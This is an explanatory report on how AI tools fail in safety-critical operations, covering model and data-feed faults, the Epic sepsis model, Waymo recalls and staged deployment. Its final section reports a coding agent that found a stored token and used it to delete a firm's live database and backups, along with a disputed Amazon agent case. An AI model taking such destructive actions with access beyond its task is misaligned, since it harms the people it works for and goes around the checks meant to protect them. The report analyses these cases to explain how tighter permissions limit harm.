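# How AI tools fail in safety-critical operations, and how staged deployment limits the harm

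## AI tools in safety-critical work: the basic terms

An AI tool is a product that combines a learned model with the software, sensors and procedures through which it acts or advises. A learned model is a program that developers train on many past cases, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases. Safety-critical operations are those in which an error can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Hospitals, airlines, power grids, chemical plants and road transport all involve such operations.

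In January 2024 the US federal agencies responsible for the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors reported more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in those sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Predictive tools were the most common, and companies had mainly put AI into functions they had already partly automated. Those findings are now dated, and *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for new guidance from the US standards agency NIST, lists autonomous robots and vehicles, plant monitoring systems and agents that respond to cyberattacks among the tools that infrastructure operators may use.

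### Attacks and failures

On 29 April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published *Mitigating AI Risk: Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*. DHS (2024) prepared it with its cybersecurity agency, CISA, under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The guidelines sort the risks into three categories:

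- attacks using AI, in which someone uses AI to plan, improve or scale up an attack on infrastructure
- attacks targeting AI systems, in which someone goes after an AI system that supports the infrastructure
- failures in AI design and implementation, which need no attacker

A design and implementation failure happens when shortcomings in how people plan, structure, introduce or run an AI tool lead to "malfunctions or other unintended consequences" and so affect the work of the infrastructure. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* reproduces this definition.

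GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, quotes CISA's earlier version from December 2023, which had "malfunctions or unintended behavior" in the same place. The drafters may not have meant much by the change, but "consequences" is the better word, because a tool can behave exactly as its designers intended and still have consequences that nobody wanted.

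Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* summarises the common failures in this category as autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability. Brittleness, in ordinary engineering usage, means that a tool works well on cases like those it learned from and breaks down on others. Inscrutability means that people cannot work out why the tool produced a given output, so they struggle to tell a good warning from a bad one or to find the cause of a mistake afterwards. Many buyers want autonomy, but it becomes a failure when a tool has more freedom to act than anyone has shown to be safe. It also makes brittleness and inscrutability more dangerous, because fewer people can catch a wrong output before it takes effect.

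It is hard to say how often tools fail in these ways compared with how often someone attacks them. GAO examined 17 of the agencies' risk assessments, which the agencies had 90 days to write, and found that none measured both the probability and the severity of harm. Only one gave likelihoods. The US Department of Energy similarly separates "unintentional failure modes" from adversarial attacks, and Dark Reading's *Feds* calls design and implementation failures far more likely to cause trouble than attacks. That claim is plausible, but it is based on a journalist's judgement rather than a count.

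DHS used this division again in a November 2024 framework, according to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. In December 2025, CISA and foreign partners added joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment.

### One wrong output, from fault to accident

A hypothetical hospital tool warns nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate, meaning to get suddenly and dangerously worse. It assesses 100 patients a day, of whom 2% deteriorate. Before the hospital bought the tool, its developers measured its sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 95%. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the tool gives a warning. Specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it gives no warning.

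Over ten days the tool makes 1,000 assessments, and 20 of the patients deteriorate. It warns about 16 of them and misses 4. Of the 980 who stay stable, it correctly gives no warning for 931 and raises a false alarm for 49. The nurses therefore get 65 warnings, of which about one in four is correct. Although the tool catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and correctly gives no warning for 95% of those who don't, most of its warnings are false because stable patients outnumber the others by 49 to 1.

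One of the four misses began with the training data. Few patients in the developers' records were taking beta-blockers, drugs that hold the heart rate down, and the model came to depend heavily on a fast pulse as a sign of trouble. That dependence was a fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary of computer engineering. It defines a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error, and calls the fault dormant while it causes none. This fault lay dormant for weeks, until a patient on beta-blockers started to bleed internally after an operation. The patient's pulse barely rose, and the model computed a low risk when the true risk was high.

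The wrong number inside the system is an error. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and many errors never cause one. If the number had been too low but still above the warning threshold, the nurse would have seen the warning anyway. Here the number falls below the threshold, so the system fails by leaving the screen blank.

The blank screen has not yet hurt anyone, but there is now a hazard because a patient is deteriorating and nobody who could help knows it. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. A nurse might walk past, see that the patient is grey and sweating, and call a doctor. If instead the ward is short of staff, nobody looks in for two hours, and the patient dies, the death is the accident,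 which the handbook calls a loss.

Engineers distinguish hazards from accidents because they can control hazards much better than accidents. In the handbook's example, engineers at a nuclear plant can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that would carry it towards a city. Similarly, a hospital cannot prevent every internal bleed, but it can make it unlikely that one goes unseen.

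The chain is less clear-cut than this account suggests, because someone has to judge where the fault lies. An investigator could reasonably name the choice of training records, the hospital's decision to use the tool on patients taking beta-blockers, or the lack of a second check that does not depend on the pulse. It is also debatable whether the tool failed at all. At 80% sensitivity, the tool is expected to miss four in every 20 deteriorating patients, so this miss was within the specification the hospital agreed to when it bought the tool. However, Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a service meets a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for.

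Such cases are common in software generally. The MIT engineer Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, traces most software-related losses to errors in the requirements. The developers made wrong or incomplete assumptions about how the larger system worked, or did not plan for a state it could enter. The software then behaved unsafely even though it did what they intended.

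### What the tool may do

How far a wrong output travels depends on the role that people give the tool. There are four roles in common use.

A tool that informs shows people information and leaves them to decide how to respond. The Epic Deterioration Index, which many US hospitals already use, is similar to the invented example. It is a score that appears in the patient's electronic record.

A tool that recommends proposes a particular decision, which takes effect only if a person agrees. In nuclear plants' corrective action programmes, for example, staff report the defects they notice and colleagues rank the reports by importance. Slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mention AI products that can propose this ranking.

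A tool that acts unless stopped carries out its own decisions while a person watches and can step in. In 2023, ENEOS Materials adopted an AI controller from Yokogawa that adjusts the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan. Operators in the control room can take over.

A tool that acts alone makes decisions without a person watching each one. Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several US cities with no one in the driver's seat. Remote staff can advise the car in unclear situations, but it brakes and steers without waiting for them.

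Others have drawn up similar scales. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into levels by its relation to the human user. The lowest, level 0, covers automated information handling with no link to decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe modes of human oversight for AI in infrastructure in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. The scales correspond roughly as follows, with the hospital tool as an example.

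| Role | The hospital tool in this role | EASA level | Oversight mode in Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows a risk score or a warning | 1 | No direct counterpart |
| Recommends | Proposes calling the emergency team; a nurse decides | 1 | Human in the loop |
| Acts unless stopped | Calls the team unless a nurse cancels | 2 | Human on the loop |
| Acts alone | Changes a drug infusion by itself | 3 | Human out of the loop |

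Sharma and Pursiainen describe another mode, human in command, in which people set the goals, limits and rules that a tool works within. It suits crises, where someone has to answer politically and legally for the trade-offs.

The step from "in the loop" to "on the loop" matters because it changes what happens when the human does nothing. Suppose a tool detects an emergency while the nurse is busy with another patient. If the nurse is in the loop, the tool only recommends calling the emergency team, and nobody comes until the nurse acts. If the nurse is on the loop, the tool calls the team itself unless the nurse stops it.

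More human control is not always safer. Balancing load on an electricity grid can require a response within milliseconds, and a person approving each step would be too slow to stop a cascade of failures. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation there if the system is safe by design. For decisions with grave consequences, such as how to restore service after an outage, they want a human to approve first. One system may need several of these modes at once.

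The deployment, not the model, determines a tool's role. All four versions of the hospital tool could run on the same software and make the same mistakes, but a false alarm would take only a glance from a nurse in the first row of the table and could put an unneeded drug into a patient's vein in the last. A developer's test results therefore cannot show whether a tool is safe enough until someone specifies what it will be allowed to do.

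### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Software assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a program will do what its users need. For ordinary code, engineers write down what the program must do, programmers turn each requirement into instructions, and testers check the instructions against the requirements. This process fails from the start for a learned model. According to the NRC, an AI algorithm learns to recognise patterns from data instead of being coded with specific instructions for its task.

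A hand-written alarm might follow the rule "warn if the pulse stays above 120 for five minutes". A reviewer can find the line of code that does this, and a doctor can object that the rule will miss patients on beta-blockers. The learned model in the hospital tool has no such line. Its developers trained it to match past outcomes as often as possible, and its treatment of patients on beta-blockers depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during that training.

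Testing does not fill the gap, because there are too many possible inputs to check. If a tool takes in 20 measurements and each can have only ten values, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible patients. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years. Ordinary programs also have enormous numbers of possible inputs, but testers can use the code to decide which ones to check. If the rule is "above 120", a tester can learn a good deal about every other pulse by testing 119, 120 and 121, because the program treats all values on the same side of the line alike. With a learned model, a correct output for one patient does not guarantee a correct output for another who differs slightly.

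When a programmer changes one line of ordinary code, colleagues can often trace which functions depend on it and retest those. Retraining a model, which means running the learning algorithm again with new data, can change all of its numbers at once. If two versions of the hospital tool both have a sensitivity of 80%, each misses 20 out of 100 deteriorating patients, but not necessarily the same 20. In the extreme case, the new version misses 20 patients whom the old one would have caught.

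Ordinary software is also hard to assure. Leveson argues that engineers cannot feasibly assure today's large systems after building them. Late changes are so expensive, she argues, that there is pressure not to find serious problems, and assurance becomes a formality. Her example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report found that the people assuring the aircraft had tried to show that it was safe when they should have looked for features that might make it unsafe. Learned models have the same weaknesses, and they also lack written rules that a sceptical reviewer could read.

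Regulators are still working out a substitute. EASA has developed guidance on "learning assurance", which puts much of the scrutiny on the data and the training process. It opened consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI only in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). In the nuclear industry, AI systems may need additional testing before they go into operation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC slides outline a paper on AI principles whose title names Canada, the UK and the US. The paper relies on existing safety engineering until there are agreed standards, and sorts AI uses by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the tool has.

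### The usual stages

If neither the code nor the tests can settle how a tool will behave, some of the evidence has to come from use, and the users should risk as little as possible while they gather it. Staged deployment is the practice of putting a tool into use in steps of growing exposure or authority, where each step depends on evidence from the one before. Exposure is the amount of use in which the tool could do harm, counted in patients, miles, flights or hours. Between two stages lies a gate, a decision point whose criteria the organisation has written down in advance. Names and details differ between industries, but for the hospital tool the usual order would be:

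1. Offline test: the developers run the tool on stored records of patients whose outcomes they already know.
2. Silent trial: the tool runs on live data and its outputs go into a log, but no nurse or doctor sees them.
3. Supervised pilot: trained staff on one ward see the warnings and check each patient for themselves before acting.
4. Limited use: a few wards rely on the tool in daily work, within fixed limits on which patients it covers and what it may do.
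5. Full use: the whole hospital uses the tool for every patient it was approved for, and staff keep monitoring it.

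## How models go wrong on live data

The offline test comes first in that sequence because it is cheap and cannot hurt anyone. Developers usually run it on held-out data, which are cases they set aside at random from the same records that supplied the training data. A good score means the model should do well on further cases of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model will do on a ward with different patients, or on the same ward two years later.

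### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The inputs, the base rate of the outcome, or the relation between inputs and outcome can change.

Suppose the hospital starts using its deterioration tool on a heart ward. Far more of the patients there take beta-blockers, so the inputs have changed. A patient with a given pulse, blood pressure and drug list is as likely to deteriorate as before, but the gap in the training records now affects many more patients. Staff can spot this change without waiting to see who deteriorates, by comparing this month's pulses, ages and drug lists with those in the training records. To measure how much worse the tool performs, they need to test it on cases from the heart ward. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility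 in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a shifted performance evaluation, in which testers change the data in one specific way, for instance by using a different measuring instrument, and see how far average performance drops.

A changed base rate does its harm through arithmetic. The share of warnings that are correct, known as the positive predictive value or PPV, is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

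If the hospital tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of its alerts that are correct falls from about one in four to about one in seven on a healthier ward where 1% of patients deteriorate, and rises to about half where 6% do. Nurses on the healthier ward would see about six false alarms for every correct alert. A hospital can estimate this share before buying a tool by putting its own patients' deterioration rate into the formula.

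The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, but in real hospitals they often don't. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, examined 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They measured how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients without it. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among emergency patients triaged as less urgent, 0.1% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.95. Among those needing immediate care, 18.2% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.74. Very ill patients probably resemble one another whether or not they have sepsis,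 so a higher base rate tends to come with harder cases.

A change in how inputs relate to outcomes is the hardest to notice, because the inputs can look the same as before. If the hospital starts giving fluids early to everyone with low blood pressure, low blood pressure becomes a weaker predictor of deterioration. The tool can also cause this kind of change itself. When a warning leads to treatment that prevents a collapse, the record shows a stable patient and what looks like a false alarm. If developers retrain the model on those records, it will learn to rate such patients as low risk.

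This problem shows up only in outcome data. For example, staff can take all the patients whose predicted risk fell between 10% and 20% and check whether the share who deteriorated this quarter matches the share in the training data. Before deployment, developers can get some of the same evidence by training on older records and testing on the most recent year, rather than on a random sample that mixes the years together. Neither check rules out later drift, so monitoring has to continue for as long as the tool is in use.

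### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin cancer from photographs. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous with surgical ink, and the model relied heavily on the ink. In a clinic, the model is supposed to help the doctor make that judgement, so the ink would not yet be there.

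More photographs of the same kind would not have fixed this. The doctors may have used information from outside the picture, and the ink reflected some of it. A model that ignores the ink therefore does worse on held-out photographs than one that uses it, and a buyer who compares products by test score would pick the model that relies on the ink.

The hospital tool could go wrong in a similar way. Nurses take measurements more often from patients who worry them, so the number of measurements per hour predicts deterioration quite well. A model that relies on this number mostly reflects what the nurses already suspect. On the ward, it would give late warnings about patients staff are already watching. It would perform worst for patients nobody was worried about, the ones the hospital bought it for.

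Testers can look for a shortcut by changing one feature that shouldn't matter and checking whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. For the skin model, testers would score the same lesion with and without ink. For the hospital tool, they could copy a patient's record, delete every second measurement while keeping the trend, and compare the two scores. It also helps to exclude every score produced after a doctor or nurse had acted, then recalculate the accuracy.

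### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They looked back at 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores, which the software had computed every 15 minutes, with who developed sepsis.

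Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, about 7% of the total. Epic's model missed 1,709 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. About one alert in eight was correct. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC here was 0.63. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, the group with the most to gain from a warning.

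Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between Epic's results and his team's in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases in its training data from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, when they recognised it. It also took antibiotics as an input, and an order for them usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened.

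Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two groups had defined sepsis and its onset differently. That is fair, but hospitals want such a tool mainly to find sepsis that doctors have not yet recognised, and the Michigan definition comes closer to measuring how well it does this.

Later tests suggest that the sepsis model also did poorly in many other places, and that its performance varied between them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. According to TechTarget, a review by researchers at Northwell Health found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model and 0.79 for the Epic Deterioration Index. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer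 patients and more patients with several illnesses, a pattern that distribution shift between hospitals would produce.

These figures are for the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems after they switched to the second version. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. They set the alert threshold at each site so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

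| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 1, four systems, 2023–25 | Version 2, same four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (fixed) | 60% (fixed) |
| Correct alerts (PPV) | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. Its AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86 on the harder test of whether each single score correctly predicted sepsis within the next four hours. Most of its alerts are still false, which adds to the alarm burden on staff.

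The results might make the new version look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which suggests that this effect was not large. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They found an AUC of 0.89 under the same definition of sepsis, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other common ones. The improvement looks real, but the four-system study did not try to measure whether it saves lives.

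Epic reported that by August 2025 about 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Underspecification

Two versions of the hospital tool can have the same sensitivity but miss different patients. D'Amour and colleagues trace this to underspecification, which means that the training process could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and doesn't determine whether x is 3 or 8.

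In the hospital's training records, pulse and breathing rate usually rise together before a patient deteriorates. A model can rely on pulse, breathing rate or any mixture of the two and reach 80% sensitivity in each case. The training data contain too few patients on beta-blockers to distinguish between these models, but only the models that rely on breathing rate give a warning for those patients. Which model the developers get depends on choices that nobody regards as medical, such as the random numbers used to start training.

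D'Amour and colleagues showed this by training models repeatedly with the same data and method, changing only such arbitrary choices. They did it for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The models in each group performed practically equally on held-out data. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one behaviour. In all four fields, some models in a group coped with a given stress test and others did not. If the training data had simply been wrong for the job, all the models in a group should have shown much the same defect.

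Underspecification often shows up as complaints from one ward after an update, even though the overall score has not changed. A hospital can look for it beforehand by asking the supplier to train, say, ten versions that differ only in their random starting numbers, and to report each version's sensitivity for separate groups, such as patients on beta-blockers, patients over 80 and patients just out of surgery. If the ten versions have similar sensitivity overall but range from 40% to 75% for patients on beta-blockers, the training data did not determine how the model should assess those patients, and how well the version on sale works for them is a matter of chance.

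Underspecification is a more hopeful diagnosis than a shortcut like the surgical ink. Removing the ink lowers accuracy on the held-out test, but with underspecification, a model that behaves well may already be among the candidates with equal test scores. D'Amour and colleagues found that steering training towards such a model need not lower the test score. Someone must still think of beta-blockers first, because a stress test covers only the behaviour its designers had in mind.

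### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. Miscalibration is any systematic mismatch between the two. It is most dangerous when an input is unlike anything in the training data, because most models return a number for any input.

A simplified version of the hospital tool shows the mechanism. Suppose it uses only the pulse, computes z = 0.05 × (pulse − 80) − 4, and converts z into a risk with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A pulse of 80 gives a risk of about 2%, and a pulse of 120 gives 12%. If the sensor slips off the patient's finger and sends a pulse of 0, the formula returns 0.03%, the lowest risk it can give for any pulse, even though the patient's heart may have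 stopped. The further an input lies from the training data, the closer the formula's output can get to 0% or 100%. Many larger models end in a similar function and can fail in a similar way.

Missing data can cause the same problem less visibly. When Dutta and colleagues prepared their records, they took a blank oxygen supply field to mean the patient was breathing room air. That is usually right, but it is wrong for a patient on oxygen whose nurse forgot to fill in the field.

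Scores can also mislead even when the inputs are normal. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. In the four-system study, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory, in Georgia, needed 37. A doctor who moved between them and kept the old rule of thumb would misread the scores.

One remedy is for the tool to withhold its answer. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. But between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and so never had a usable score beforehand. A blank is safer than a wrong number only if staff know that it means "not assessed" rather than "low risk".

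To test a tool for overconfidence, testers should first compare predicted with actual risk separately for each important group of patients, since a tool can overestimate risk for one group, underestimate it for another, and still look calibrated on average. They should then give it inputs it was never meant to handle, such as readings from a disconnected sensor, a temperature in Fahrenheit where it expects Celsius, or the vital signs of a small child, and check that it withholds the score or flags the problem. They can also compare several versions of the model trained from different random starts. If the versions disagree sharply about a patient, the training data provided little basis for a prediction, but they can also agree and be wrong. Software can also run some of these checks on live inputs.

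### Fabricated output from language models

Language models have a related weakness. They generate text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far, and nothing in that process requires a matching fact in the patient's record. Suppose the hospital adds a language model to write handover summaries from the nurses' notes. Most medical summaries mention allergies, so the model may write "no known allergies" even if nobody has asked this patient. The next doctor may then rely on that statement and prescribe penicillin.

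Staff can later compare a wrong risk score with what happened, but a fabricated sentence is harder to catch because it reads just like the correct ones around it. Fabrications also tend to occur where the record has gaps, such as when a patient arrived an hour ago on a busy night, and readers then have the least other information to check against. Similarly, an engineer who asks a plant assistant for a valve setting that isn't in the manual may receive a typical value for valves of that type. Giving the model the right documents helps, but it can still misreport them or invent details they don't contain.

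Small error rates add up quickly in long texts. If 1% of sentences contain a fabrication and a summary has 30 sentences, about 26% of summaries contain at least one, assuming the errors are independent. A supplier may quote the rate per sentence, which is much lower than the rate per patient that a hospital cares about.

The most revealing test uses records with known gaps. For example, testers delete the allergy entry from a real record and ask for a summary. The tool should leave allergies out or, better, say that the information is missing. Testers should repeat the request several times, because the same input can produce different text. Clinicians then check every sentence against the record and mark errors that could change treatment. They also need to count omissions, since a tool can avoid fabrication by leaving out important information. An error rate measured on complete, tidy records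 will probably be too low for a ward where many records are incomplete and messy.

### Two driving failures of 2026

In each of these examples, the tool gave wrong output about the patient. A tool can also act wrongly on correct information. A driverless car has to detect what is around it, keep track of things that pass out of view, and decide what to do. Detection worked in two of the failures that Waymo reported in 2026 to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

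On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The car had detected the hazard and didn't need to remember anything, so the failure was in its decision to continue. The filing gives no cause. The software may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if it stopped in a fast lane, but this is a guess.

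The car had already recognised the flood, so more pictures of floods would not have fixed this. In the right test, engineers bypass the cameras and give the planning software a correct report of deep water ahead. They then vary the speed and the traffic behind, and check that the car stops or turns away each time. On the same day, as a first remedy, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive to keep them away from such roads. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software while the company worked on a permanent fix.

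On 8 May another Waymo car approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* recounts what Waymo told the regulator. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection appeared clear, the car drove in and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

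Memory is the most likely point of failure here. The car detected the officer's signal and obeyed it, but only until the officer was out of view. TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture. The software may instead have stored the gesture under a rule that let it expire too soon, which would be a failure of decision. Perception played a smaller part in the crash, since the car could not detect the other vehicle behind the obstacle. A human driver could not have seen it either, but would have had the officer's order as a reason to wait.

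A test that kept the officer in full view would have missed this fault. After the signal, engineers need to hide the officer for one second, then five, then twenty, and check that the car stays put until someone waves it on. Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The formal recall followed on 19 November. It appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

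A failure cannot always be traced to a single step. In June Waymo had filed another recall because its cars could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first is a decision error and the second a perception error, so fixing one would not fix the other.

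## How the systems around a model fail

A tool can malfunction even when its model does well on every test, because the tool also depends on other software to gather the model's inputs, carry its outputs to a screen or a brake, and limit what the model can change. Sometimes a person must also approve the next step. Offline tests feed the model prepared data and leave out nearly all of these other parts.

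### Faults in the data feed

An input fault is a wrong, missing or late value sent to a model that would have given a good answer with the right data. Suppose a nurse moves a heart monitor from bed 4 to bed 7 and nobody updates the records. The hospital's risk-scoring tool now assigns the pulse of the patient in bed 7 to the patient in bed 4. If the patient in bed 4 starts to bleed, the tool will keep computing a low risk from the steady pulse of the patient in bed 7. Every reading is real and within the normal range, so a check for impossible values won't catch the mistake.

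Changed units can be just as hard to spot. Doctors worry when a patient produces less than about 0.5 millilitres of urine per kilogram of body weight per hour. Suppose the tool converts weights from pounds to kilograms, and the hospital buys new scales that already send kilograms. The tool then treats a 70 kg patient as weighing 70 pounds, or 32 kg. If this patient produces 21 ml an hour, the true figure is a worrying 0.3, but the tool computes 0.66 and gives no warning. A few very frail adults do weigh 32 kg, so the software can't reject the number as impossible.

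Delays in data entry and processing can make a tool's warnings come later in practice than in an offline test. Stored records usually show when a nurse took a measurement, but on a busy ward the nurse may type it in 45 minutes later, and the tool may take another 15 minutes to compute the next score. If developers tested the tool as though each value were available immediately, a warning that seemed to come two hours ahead would give only one hour's notice on the ward.

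The best protection is to send each value with its patient, unit and time of measurement, and to have the software reject values that lack any of these labels or were measured too long ago. Staff can also watch for sudden changes. If the average weight of all patients halves overnight, the likely cause is a fault in the data feed.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

An interface fault occurs when the builders of one part of a system relied on something about a connecting part that is no longer true. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, published a detailed account of an interface fault that took down much of its network on 18 November 2025. The network was not a safety system, but the same chain of events could happen in a hospital.

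Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request to a website is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model uses a list of individual traits of a request, called features. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new file of these features, and Cloudflare sent it to all the machines in its network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed the database's access settings, which let users see a second set of tables. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database, so it now returned duplicates, and the file more than doubled in length. The traffic-handling software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, which had seemed ample because the model used about 60. The new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and from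 11:28 visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Nobody had changed the model. The engineers were changing the database gradually, so at first the query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. They eventually stopped producing the file and restored an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard for a while, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

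Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many human visitors. In a hospital, this kind of failure would be more dangerous than a crash, because staff could mistake false zeros for a sign that patients were healthy.

Cloudflare decided to check its own files as strictly as it checks files from customers, and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network. Software that rejects a bad file can also keep using the last good one, which in this case would have been only minutes old. Sending each new file to a few machines first would also have limited the damage.

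### An agent with too much access

A tool's permissions set an upper limit on the damage a wrong output can do. In April 2026 an AI coding agent, a language model that can write code and run commands, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, blames both the agent and Railway, the firm that hosted the data. By his account, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with one command. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the newest backup he could recover at the time was three months old.

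Railway agrees on the central facts. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the agent found a long-lived token, a kind of digital key, stored on disk and used it to send a delete command through Railway's interface for other programs. That interface had always carried out valid commands immediately because automated scripts depend on this, while people who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface for programs.

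Abdelwahab calls it ironic that Railway had already built much of the protection and the agent went around it. That is true but a weak defence, because protecting only the route that people use does little to stop programs that have another route. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* supports Crane on a related point. Its writer created a Railway token and found no option to limit what it could do. The agent also chose a clearly bad command, which a better model might have avoided. But if the token had worked only on a test copy of the data, the same command would have done PocketOS very little harm.

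Amazon disputes a similar story. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's sources, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon also said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon says the event affected a single cost-tracking service in one region, and it now requires peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

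Amazon has a point, because the permissions were wrong no matter who or what used them. But an ordinary script runs only the commands someone wrote into it, while an agent can choose any command its permissions allow. Unneeded access that did no harm for years can therefore become dangerous once an agent has it.

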